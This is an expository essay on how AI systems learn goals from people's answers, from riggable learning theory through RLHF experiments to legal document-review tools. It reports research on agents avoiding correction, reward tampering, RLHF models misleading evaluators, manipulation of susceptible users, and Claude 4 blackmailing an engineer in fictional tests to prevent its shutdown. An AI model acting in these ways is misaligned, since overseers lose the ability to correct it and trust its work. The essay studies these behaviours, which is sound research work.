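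If the system ends up with the right goal, people may be glad that it carried on. The danger arises when its list of possible goals omits the right one, or when it misinterprets what people do. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. This AI would have reason to ask which colours people like, but not whether they want paperclips.

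The objection applies mainly to systems that can learn people's goals without their cooperation. A less capable learner may depend on people's answers for a long time, and while it does, it has an incentive to defer to them. But uncertainty about the goal cannot make up for a bad method of learning it, because the uncertainty eventually ends.

### A detour to avoid an answer

In an assistance game, the learner's goal is whatever the person really wants, so an answer can change the learner's beliefs but not its goal. In a simpler design, the learner pursues the goal it currently thinks most likely and switches goals when the evidence changes. Another article on Arbital shows how this simpler learner can come to avoid asking questions.

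Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel, and it is 60% sure that the user wants it at home and 40% sure that the user wants it at the office. Delivering to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0. The robot sets out for the home, and one route passes the restaurant where the user is having lunch. If the user sees the robot going the wrong way, they will say so and it will change course. A robot that judges by its present goal of delivering to the home expects 0.6 if the user sees it and 1 if not, so it would give up as much as 0.4 to take a detour that avoids the user. A robot that aims to deliver wherever the user wants expects 1 if the user sees it and 0.6 if not, so it would give up the same amount to go past the restaurant.

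In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) described an agent that updates its values as one that selects its future values. The agent can steer this selection if its current values or expected rewards affect how it gathers evidence.

### The child who asks one parent

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, worked out when such steering is possible. Their example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to choose. The parent's answer settles the child's goal. Banking is the easier goal, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". How much the child can gain by choosing which parent to ask depends on what the child believes beforehand.

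| The child's belief about the answers | "Banker" if the child asks the mother | "Banker" if the child asks the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

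A learning process, in their definition, is any rule that assigns a probability to each goal R given the complete history h of what the learner did and observed. It is *uninfluenceable* if the goal depends only on which possible world μ the learner is in, so that

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all possible worlds.

The learner's actions can then help it find out which world it is in, but they cannot change which goal is right. If both parents are certain to give the same answer, the child who asks either of them learns an answer that was already settled.

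A process is *unriggable* if the learner cannot change, on average, which goal it ends up with. Formally, let e(h) be the average of the possible goals after history h, weighted by their probabilities. From any point onwards, the expected value of e(h) must be the same for every policy the learner could follow. If the parents' answers are independent, the child has a 50% chance of each career whichever parent they ask, so the process is unriggable. But it is still influenceable, because in a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's career depends on which parent they ask and not only on the world.

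If the process is *riggable*, the learner's choices shift the average. The child already knows both answers and expects 10 from asking the mother and 1 from asking the father, so the child asks the mother and learns nothing from her.

A small change in what the learner can find out can make an unriggable process riggable. Suppose the parents' answers are independent, but the child can overhear the father's opinion before deciding whom to ask. The child asks the father if he favours banking, and if he favours medicine, asks the mother instead, since she might say "banker". The chance of banking rises from 50% to 75% and the expected reward from 5.5 to 7.75. Similarly, a content filter that could predict its moderators' answers, and received more reward under a rule that was easy to follow, could increase its reward by sending its questions to whichever moderator preferred that rule.

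A riggable learner may choose an action that scores worse than an alternative under every goal it might learn. If asking the mother lowers the score by 1 under either goal, the child still asks her, because 9 is more than 1. An example in the discussion of *Why we want unbiased learning processes* has a worse outcome. An agent can give a person heroin or ask first. If it gives the drug, it will see the person's ecstasy and learn a goal that scores giving heroin at 5 and asking at 7. If it asks, the person will refuse, and it will learn a goal that scores giving heroin at −1 and asking at 1. Both goals rank asking higher, but the agent expects 5 from giving the drug and 1 from asking, so it gives the drug without asking.

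Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal learner with an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice of this kind. They also prove that the goals of any riggable process can be replaced with others for which the best policy includes such a sacrifice.

### Losing at chess on purpose

A learner can defeat the purpose of a learning process even when the process is unriggable. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goals, so that whichever side it plays, it will want the other to win. The goal is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If the agent would win half its games by trying to win and lose 99% by trying to lose, reversing the goals raises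 its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.99.

By the main theorem, every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, if the set of possible worlds is large enough, then for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected goals after every history. The two processes also have the same best policy.

An equivalent uninfluenceable process can still lead to bad behaviour. In the chess example, it has the same best policy as the original process, so the agent would still lose on purpose. The equivalent process can also involve strange goals. When the child's parents answer independently, the construction sets the right goal in a world where both would say "banker" to one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. These mixtures give the right result when averaged over the worlds that fit the answer the child hears, but neither parent would recognise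 them. An uninfluenceable process also does not ensure that the goal is a good one. A child whose fixed goal was to hear their parents say "well done" could not change that goal but would have a good reason to pressure them into saying it.

### The answer people would have given

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose designers tell an agent to pursue the goal written in an envelope. The agent cannot affect a goal that somebody wrote an hour ago, but if somebody will write it in an hour, the agent can write its own instead. To prevent this, the designers can tell the agent to pursue the goal that people would have written in an hour if they had never turned it on. The agent can still put a note in the envelope, but the note is no evidence of what people would have written.

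More generally, the designer picks a default policy, and the right goal in each possible world is the one the learner would have learned there by following that policy. The learner may depart from the policy, but it cannot change the goal by doing so.

The researchers tested this in a four-by-three grid. Money, worth 10 to a banker, is one square north of the learner's starting position, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, is one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and before asking either parent, the learner gives each goal a 50% chance. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The table shows the best policies the learners found by trial and error, with rewards measured by the mother's answer.

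| What the learner expects the parents to say | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking: −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope at once: 0.9 |
| Any combination, all equally likely | Asks the father and obeys: 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys: 5.0 |
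| The same answer, either equally likely | Asks the father and obeys: 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys: 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary learner can predict their answer but avoids asking for it. As long as it does not ask, it gives banking a 50% chance and expects 4.9 from the money. When the parents' answers are independent, it asks the father only because he is closer, and expects 5.2. Half the time the mother would have disagreed with him, which reduces its true average to 2.45.

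The counterfactual learner could hardly have lost this comparison, since the researchers scored both learners by its definition of the right goal. The experiment is more useful for showing how an ordinary learner fails. It also shows how little an onlooker can infer when a learner asks no questions. The counterfactual learner whose mother would say "banker" and the ordinary learner whose parents would both say "doctor" both walk straight to the money without asking anyone, but only the counterfactual learner is right to do so.

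The remedy requires designers to choose the default policy in advance, decide whose answer counts, and define "parent" and "asking" precisely enough for a machine. The learner must also be able to work out what people would have said, which may be difficult once its actions have changed them. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs. This conflicts with oversight, because supervisors need to be able to correct a learner that has the wrong goal. The version in which nobody turned the agent on has another drawback, because people would be answering without having seen the agent's work. Christiano and colleagues found that answers were more useful when people gave them throughout training, as they saw new behaviour.

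Arbital's article on the delivery robot suggests a less demanding remedy. Most users would say, if asked, that the robot should not avoid them to escape correction, and the robot can learn this preference in the same way that it learns where to deliver parcels. The article describes this solution as more ad hoc but easier to use in systems with limited memory and computing power. It works only if the robot has learned the preference correctly and applies it to situations the user never mentioned.

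### Separating learning from acting

Designers could respond to all these examples by separating learning from acting. People answer questions, the designer freezes the resulting goal, and the system starts pursuing it only afterwards. The system's actions then can't change the answers, so it gains nothing by trying to influence them. Standard RLHF works this way when the reward model stays fixed while the language model trains against it. The same Arbital article accepts that many tasks allow this separation, but points out that a system that asks when it is unsure has to mix learning with acting.

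Many designers repeat the two phases in rounds so that people can judge the system's latest behaviour. Whether the incentive returns then depends on which rewards the training counts. Suppose the child does chores, asks a parent, and then starts a career. If training counts only the reward from the chores, the choice of parent doesn't affect the child's score. If it also counts the career, scored by whichever goal the child has by then, asking the mother, who will say "banker", scores 10, and asking the father, who will say "doctor", scores 1. If it scores the career by the child's current goal, a child who currently wants to be a banker has no reason to seek a new goal but good reason to avoid the father.

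This last design is a standard remedy for reward tampering. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which summarises research on the problem, reports that an agent has no incentive to tamper with its rewards if it judges the future by its current reward function, or if designers evaluate it counterfactually. The delivery robot avoids the restaurant because it judges the future by its current goal. The first condition can therefore stop a learner from rewriting its own goal and still give it a reason to prevent people from doing so.

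Counting only the rewards within a round avoids both problems, but people's answers can still reward influence that nobody planned. Suppose a language model sometimes adds a flattering phrase, and people choose the response with the phrase 70% of the time when two responses are otherwise equal. Under the standard RLHF formula, a reward model fitted to these choices scores the phrase at 0.85, since σ(0.85) is 0.70. Training then makes the phrase more common. In the next round, people compare new variants of it, and the most persuasive ones score highest. This can happen even if the model doesn't look beyond the current round. Separation removes the reason to plan such influence but does not stop training from selecting for it. Experiments are needed to measure how often this misleads people.

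### When the answerer changes

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) defines *feedback tampering* as influencing the users who train a reward model. It distinguishes this from rewriting the reward function's code and from manipulating its inputs. Freezing the reward model prevents new feedback from changing it, but an agent may still be able to rewrite the code or manipulate the inputs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning theory places the reward mechanism outside the agent's environment, but a real agent's rewards are stored on a computer inside that environment.

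One defence against feedback tampering is to compare several answerers. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) simulates three: one rates a trap accurately, one finds it moderately appealing, and one rates it erratically. The learner measures the spread of their ratings and gives less weight to rewards they disagree on. Like a majority vote, this fails when all the answerers make the same mistake, because their ratings then agree.

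People's preferences can also change for good reasons, which makes it harder to define what a learner should avoid influencing. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates a learner helping someone who is still finding out what they like. If the learner assumes that the person already knows, and departs from their preferences only through random mistakes, its help can leave them worse off than no help.

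*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that methods which treat people's preferences as fixed can reward a system for changing them in ways people may not want. It finds that a good choice of the length of time over which a system maximises its reward can partly reduce unwanted influence. The paper also compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for when preferences change, and finds that each either tends to permit unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful.

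Some influence is intended. Questions and explanations that reveal something about the learner are meant to change what people believe about it, and their answers may change as a result. A moderator who learns that her filter penalises Portuguese posts will answer differently, as she should. A rule against affecting her answers would forbid the filter from revealing the penalty. An uninfluenceable process could allow the disclosure, but its designers would have to specify in advance that her answers count as better evidence of what she wants after she learns of the penalty, and as worse evidence after flattery.

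## Experiments with language models trained on human judgments

The people who taught the robot Simon, or taught a robot arm to sort cups, saw every question the robot asked. Almost nobody sees that much of a language model's training. The developer usually decides which responses to compare, thousands of people each judge some of the pairs, and a reward model combines their judgments. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes one widely used source of these judgments, the website ChatbotArena, where visitors type a request, read responses from two models and pick the better one. Feedback of this kind often comes from anonymous, untrained people who spend about a minute on it. Each of them sees only a small part of the training, so they learn little about the model.

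The developer has all the answers and can learn more by comparing reward models fitted to different samples of them. Suppose three such models predict how often people would prefer response A to response B. For one pair of responses, all three predict 50%. For another, they predict 5%, 50% and 95%. Both average 50%, but the first pair probably divides people, while the second is probably unlike anything they have judged. The formula for information gain that allows for the answerer's own doubt gives 0 bits for one more answer on the first pair and 0.48 bits for one more on the second. Sorting pairs this way shows the developer where people disagree and where they have not answered enough questions, but it does not find pairs for which all three models wrongly predict 95%.

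All this describes the reward model, but the public will use the language model. The robot arm's beliefs about a person determined both its questions and its movements, so its questions were evidence about its behaviour. In RLHF, however, the reward model can be unsure about a medical question that the language model answers the same way every time. New comparisons of the language model's latest responses, which Christiano and colleagues found useful, show the developer more directly how the language model behaves.

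### How often models ask their users

A language model can also ask questions of the person it is working for. The answer changes how the model does the current task but usually doesn't retrain it. When the model asks, its questions show the person what it is unsure about.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested this on simulated office tasks with missing information. It ran 100 sessions with each of three models, each with a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through its actions and Claude halfway through, when a wrong guess could already have affected much of the work.

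Newer models also usually don't ask for clarification. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for users with different personalities. When users wanted information, they often left some of their requirements unsaid. GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23.0% of these runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model did so in more than 5%. The models asked 609 questions in total, of which 24% concerned something the user had left out, 53% concerned something the user had already said, and the rest were unrelated to any requirement.

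The answers in that experiment were often poor too. A program simulated the users, and 78% of its answers added details that were not in the task, while 9% contradicted it. In one typical failure, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users said 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, so all four runs failed. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others. Asking questions therefore helped little in this experiment partly because the simulated users answered badly.

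Users can get more questions by requesting them. On tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked questions in 78% of runs when the user wanted to review the action first, and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead. Most of the questions in the first group were simply requests for confirmation. These give the user a chance to stop the agent, but the user has to know in advance that a review is worthwhile.

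How often a model asks questions also depends on its *harness*, the software that connects it to its tools. *AM-Bench* (2026) paired five models with four harnesses in 20,160 runs and found that the rate of questions varied more between harnesses than between models. When an agent asks no questions, its silence may therefore reflect the harness more than the model's confidence.

Asking more questions does not necessarily help. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that on software tasks, performance often levelled off or fell as a model asked more, because irrelevant or unusable answers cluttered the information it worked from. In *LHAW* (2026), a language model classified the faults in agents' questions, and the most common fault was packing several questions into one. GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the trials in which it asked anything. Across all models, agents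 asked for too little clarification in 26% of the trials in which they asked anything, and in 48% of the trials in which they asked something but then failed the task.

### Training a model to ask

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) told models to ask when a request was unclear. The models either asked about every request or asked vague questions that did not recover the missing information. The researchers therefore trained them by reinforcement learning, with one reward for how they asked and another for when.

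The first reward is the increase in the log probability that a fixed reference model gives to the correct answer once it has the user's reply. In an invented example, the reply to "Which year do you mean?" raises the probability from 10% to 60%, which gives a reward of ln 0.6 − ln 0.1, or about 1.8. If the reply to "Could you tell me more?" raises it only to 12%, the reward is about 0.2. The second reward is positive if the model's choice to ask or answer fits a label that marks the request as ambiguous or clear, and negative if it doesn't.

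Unlike ordinary information gain, the first reward does not depend on the learner's own estimate of its uncertainty. A model that is confidently wrong still receives it for asking a question that leads towards the right answer. But the trainers need requests whose correct answers and ambiguities are already known, and these are easier to collect about facts than about what somebody wants.

Training can make models ask questions much more often. *CLEAT* (2026) reports that its trained agent asked before answering 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test. That is a much higher rate than those of the untrained agents above, although the tasks were different. When the test also included instructions that needed no clarification, the agent was right about whether to ask in 83.95% of cases.

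### Splitting a project into small questions

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for people who want an AI system to build a website but cannot fully specify it or check the code. The method produces a requirements document, which describes what the site should do and is easier to check than the site itself.

The person begins with a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". A language model turns it into a tree with five main branches: an overview, core functions, general requirements (such as security), business rules and user experience. The model works through the tree one small topic at a time, asking closed questions that the person answers by choosing or ranking options or by saying "don't care" or "don't know". It summarises the answers, adds them to a running record and revises the rest of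 the tree to fit. For example, one person chose to let guests do everything on a site as long as their work carried a guest mark, so the model changed the topic of managing guests to managing guest marks. After the last topic, the model writes the document.

To measure success, Zhou and colleagues needed to know what each user wanted. They had language models describe each of 37 real websites in a requirements document, which served as the user's true intention. DeepSeek-R1 played the user. It could see this document but was instructed to behave like someone without expertise. Another language model then calculated the share of individual requirements in the original document that the new document met.

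| Model that wrote the document | Coding tool that asked nothing | Free conversation | Tree of closed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The paper's headline figure, a 54% improvement, is Gemini's rise from 0.359 with free conversation to 0.554 with the tree. It is the largest of the three gains over free conversation. With Gemini, free conversation was easy to beat because it scored lower than asking nothing. Compared with the coding tools that asked nothing, the tree improved the score by 39% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and 4% for Claude.

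In a separate test on the core functions, carrying answers forward raised the score more than making questions easy. Closed questions alone raised it from 0.576 to 0.623, while keeping the running record and revising the tree raised it to between 0.740 and 0.764.

Real people played a small part in the study. One hired non-expert worked through ten cases, and the scores rose as this person answered more questions, but the experiment tested no other method for comparison. Zhou and colleagues also had a coding agent build websites from the documents. A language model scored the sites at 0.338 when the documents were written without any questions and 0.656 when they were made with the tree. Human judges, who rated only the sites that ran successfully, gave scores of 0.453 and 0.520, a gain about a fifth as large.

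DeepSeek-R1 was a fair but imperfect substitute for a human user. When two people answered the same questions on behalf of the same imaginary user, they agreed 72% of the time. Where they agreed, DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer 68% of the time. GPT-5 and a Claude model were unsuitable as simulated users because they failed to answer "don't care" or "don't know" as a non-expert would.

The hired person's record shows how closed questions can produce answers that reflect little of the person's own judgment. When asked about technical measures of a website's speed, the person said they did not understand. The model then asked three simpler questions, each with one option marked as recommended, and the person chose the recommended option in two of them. In another example, a user chose Alipay as the preferred payment method, and the final document listed five methods. Zhou and colleagues present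 this as balancing the user's preference with expertise, and it may well make a better website. But someone who reads the record later could mistake the model's choices for the user's.

Zhou and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask the questions. One reward penalised it for the share of "don't care" answers it received. The paper calls this learning from online user feedback, but in the experiment another simulated user gave the answers. The average score rose only from 0.527 to 0.536, and it fell on two of the five parts of the document. When the researchers added rewards based on the user's true intention, the score reached 0.559. A developer could calculate those extra rewards only if users had written down their true intention.

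A model can also earn the first reward by avoiding topics people have no opinion on. A shop owner may care about a website's colour but not about how long it keeps customers' addresses. Training would then favour questions about colour, even though a bad default for the addresses could do more harm. Zhou and colleagues warn that carrying answers forward may amplify an early misunderstanding until the system settles on the wrong goal.

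Even so, this method gives one person the whole sequence of questions before the system builds anything, which ordinary RLHF does not do. The study did not measure whether users come away with an accurate idea of what the document contains.

### When approval is the target

People's answers are useful for training only if those people can tell good work from bad. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF could make a model better at getting approval without making it better at the task. In one task, the model answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). It chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes and the full story to decide whether it was right. In the other task, the model wrote short programs, which evaluators could run and test for ten minutes. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers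 and 10 students with programming experience, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

For the story questions, the researchers trained against two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other to comparisons from ChatbotArena. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. A pilot showed that people typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. The table gives people's error rates before and after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

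| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts | Wrong answers that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

Approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and people approve 70% of the right ones. On the figures in the second row, an approved answer would have had a 60% chance of being right before training and a 50% chance afterwards, so the developer would no longer have learned anything from approval.

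The evaluators spent as much time on the trained model's work as on the original's, or slightly more. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Its programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%, and its faults were easier to spot.

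Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to build on this work and concluded that errors in the training set-up probably explained much of the result. They published their case in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, and a second version appeared in ICLR Blogposts in 2026 as *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models were never given the stories, so they could reward arguments only for sounding right. The language model was given only the beginning of each story, which in about 87% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. In the rerun with the original set-up, the language model learned to answer nearly every question with the same letter, A or B.

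Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model and complete stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained close to chance. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or rerun the other two settings. In the programming task, the software had cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there.

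In a reply printed with the first version, Wen's team defended both choices. They argued that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts, and that a reward model without the story imitates people who have no time to check a long source. But the original paper mentioned neither choice and presented its set-up as ordinary practice. The measurements of human error still stand, and they show how badly people can judge a model after training that rewards plausible answers and gives it little chance to learn true ones. In a further test, Wen's team trained models on true correctness, and these models improved at the tasks and misled people much less often. The findings are therefore a warning about feedback from people who cannot check the work, but they are poor evidence of how often RLHF misleads people who are able to check it.

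Feedback from a model's own users carries a further risk, because a response can influence the person who rates it. Chandna and colleagues say that training on user feedback, which they distinguish from training on paid evaluators' judgments, has already led systems in public use to mislead people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studied the problem with simulated users and found that models can learn to single out those who are open to manipulation. Training can thus produce the kind of influence on answers that the theory of riggable learning describes.

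Average ratings would hide such behaviour, since most users get normal responses and the manipulated users are satisfied. If one user in 50 is open to manipulation, a developer would have to read about 150 random conversations for a 95% chance of including one with such a user, and would then have to recognise what the model was doing.

### From answered cases to unanswered ones

People can judge only a tiny fraction of the situations a language model will meet, however good their answers are. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied how models behave in the rest. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent its shutdown. Nearly all of its training in good conduct had consisted of conversations, but in these tests it worked on its own with tools such as e-mail.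 The researchers think it fell back on ideas about AI from the texts it had first learned from, including science fiction, because it lacked relevant training.

To reduce misconduct, the researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of cases like the test, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which Claude behaved well. Its average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well, probably because its scores were unreliable in such situations.

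Training on transcripts in which Claude also explained its conduct in terms of its values reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this material reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not improve results on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misconduct. It also made the original test less useful, because a low score no longer indicated good behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test.

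A different set of examples generalized much better. In these, a user facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and Claude answered carefully, in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Claude itself faced no dilemma and used no tools. Three million tokens of this advice improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of cases like the test, and produced the best overall result on the separate audit. Answer quality was crucial. When the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

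Claude wrote all these answers, so the experiments show how training examples carry over to new cases, but not how well people's own judgments would. They mostly used small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why some of their methods work. But the results suggest that a model can learn more from a reason than from a verdict, much as corrected explanations helped Teso and Kersting's classifiers. A preference comparison records only which response somebody preferred, so the reward model has to infer whether they preferred it for being honest, polite or long.

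In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how an AI system should behave, then on examples of good behaviour. They found that two models trained on the same examples could adopt different values if the earlier documents differed. Both sets of values fitted the examples, so both were in the version space, and the earlier training determined which one each model learned.

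Better training has not removed the problem. Writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, Lindsey (December 2026) said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Reading the record of questions and answers

A developer who keeps the questions and answers from training can at least check which situations they cover. Claude 4's training record contained almost no conduct training with tools, and this gap helped Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail. Likewise, if the moderator's colleague thought to search the filter's log for Portuguese posts, he would find none.

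The developer can also use the record to judge how far to trust the answers, by having experts check a random sample without a time limit. Wen and colleagues could tell that approval had become misleading only because they had correct answers to compare it with.

Logs of clarifying questions need similar care because they leave out what a model assumed without asking. Most of the questions in *PersonaCUABench* were also about things the user had already said. A log is more useful when a reviewer compares it with the finished work to look for decisions that no answer supports, like the four extra payment methods.

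A developer cannot tell from the record how the model will behave in cases unlike those it covers. Li and Wichers's models could have different values even with the same record of examples. To learn how a model will behave in unfamiliar situations, a developer has to test it in them and keep those tests out of its training.

Such tests usually rely on what a model does and writes, and Lindsey expects its written reasoning to become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried an early method of this kind in 2024. It had been almost perfect at detecting flawed programs from a model that researchers had deliberately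 corrupted, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the model that Wen and colleagues had trained with RLHF.

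## Records of question-asking systems in use

In a lawsuit in the United States, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A request might cover every e-mail about a certain kind of transaction, and fewer than one in a hundred of a company's documents may match it. When software helps lawyers find the matching documents, they call the search *technology-assisted review*. In many versions, a classifier learns from people's decisions about which documents match and repeatedly asks them to judge more. The opposing side has a strong reason to look for documents these people missed.

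### Asking about the likeliest documents

*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared three ways of choosing documents for people to label. In one of them, *continuous active learning*, someone runs a keyword search, and people label a batch of the results as relevant or irrelevant. A classifier trains on those labels and scores every unread document by how likely it is to be relevant. People then read and label the highest-scoring batch, and the classifier retrains on all the labels so far. This repeats until people decide they have found enough relevant documents. Each batch in the experiments held 1,000 documents. In *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015), Cormack and Grossman needed only a short query, a description of the topic or a single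 relevant document to start the process.

This learner asks about the documents it expects to be relevant, even when it is fairly sure of the answer. Lawyers have to read the relevant documents anyway, so they get part of their work done even when the learner has correctly predicted a "yes". The moderator's filter would have gained nothing from asking a question when it was already fairly sure of the answer.

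For eight cases, the table shows how many documents people would have had to read to find 75% of the relevant ones. In the second and third methods, people label a training set, stop training, and then read down the classifier's final ranking. For these two methods, the table shows the count if people had stopped training at the best possible moment.

| Documents people label | Total for eight cases | Lowest and highest for one case |
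|---|---|---|
| The likeliest to be relevant, throughout | 75,000 | 4,000 and 18,000 |
| The least certain, then the likeliest | 83,000 | 5,000 and 18,000 |
| Random ones, then the likeliest | 365,000 | 7,000 and 99,000 |

Real teams would not know the best moment to stop training, and a wrong guess can greatly increase the number of documents required. In one case, asking about uncertain documents required 7,000 documents in total if training stopped after 5,000, but 237,000 if it stopped after 2,000.

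Cormack helped to develop the winning method. A program replayed labels from earlier reviews in place of human readers. Four of the eight cases came from real legal proceedings, where the correct answers were the documents that the original team had handed over, so any relevant document the team had overlooked counted as irrelevant. The other four came from a research exercise whose organisers had checked a random sample of documents. Random training did worst in those cases too.

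Readers see the documents that the classifier currently rates as relevant and notice when relevant ones become rare, but they learn nothing about the documents at the bottom of the ranking. Cormack and Grossman describe how a blind spot could form there under random training. Suppose 1% of a million e-mails and 1% of 100,000 spreadsheets are relevant. A random training set of 1,100 documents would include about 100 spreadsheets, with a 37% chance that none of them were relevant. The classifier might then treat all spreadsheets as irrelevant. Cormack and Grossman find it hard to imagine such a bias lasting through continuous active learning. But if the opening keyword search found only e-mails, and the relevant spreadsheets shared few words with those e-mails, readers could see thousands of well-chosen e-mails and no sign of a problem.

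### Deciding when to stop reading

Most rules for when to stop screening documents aim for a fixed *recall*, the share of all relevant documents found. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) traces this goal to lawsuits, where a party may have to disclose documents with a statistical guarantee that it has reached the target. US court rules require a lawyer to certify that the search was reasonable, not perfect, and they limit searches whose burden outweighs their likely benefit.

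Medical researchers use similar software for systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a question. The software ranks titles and abstracts, and researchers decide which studies to include. *Comparing the performance of narrow vs. broad search strategies* distinguishes software that only changes the order, so that people still read every abstract, from software that can exclude the remaining abstracts unread. With the second type, researchers can stop reading at any point and risk stopping too soon.

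A common rule is to stop reading after a run of irrelevant records. *The Efficacy of Individual Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Eating Disorders* stopped after 25 in a row, with a minimum of 124 records read. *Smartphone- and Tablet-Based Tools to Assess Cognition* stopped after 100 in a row and noted that other reviews had used from 20 to 500.

In *When to stop reviewing*, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) tested such rules in 35,000 simulated screenings of five past reviews with ASReview, a free program of this type. To reach the last relevant study, a reader had to screen an average of 2.9% of the records in one review and 76.9% in another, so no fixed percentage suited both. The longest run of irrelevant records before another relevant one averaged 2% of all records in one review and 31% in another, and it reached 61% in the worst simulation. Stopping after 25 or 100 irrelevant records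 in a row would often have been far too early.

They also tested a rule that estimates the number of relevant studies from a random sample and stops when people have found that many. If 5 of 100 sampled records are relevant, the best estimate for a set of 10,000 is 500, but the true number could easily be anywhere from 160 to 1,130. The rule stopped too early in 58% of the simulations, once with 84 relevant studies still unread. In about 40%, the estimate was too high, so people would have kept looking for studies that did not exist. This was a strict test, since one missed study counted as a failure. But Kempny and colleagues also cite a real review of 35,353 records in which the reviewers stopped after 100 irrelevant records in a row. When the reviewers checked the reference lists of the included studies, they found additional relevant studies among the unread records.

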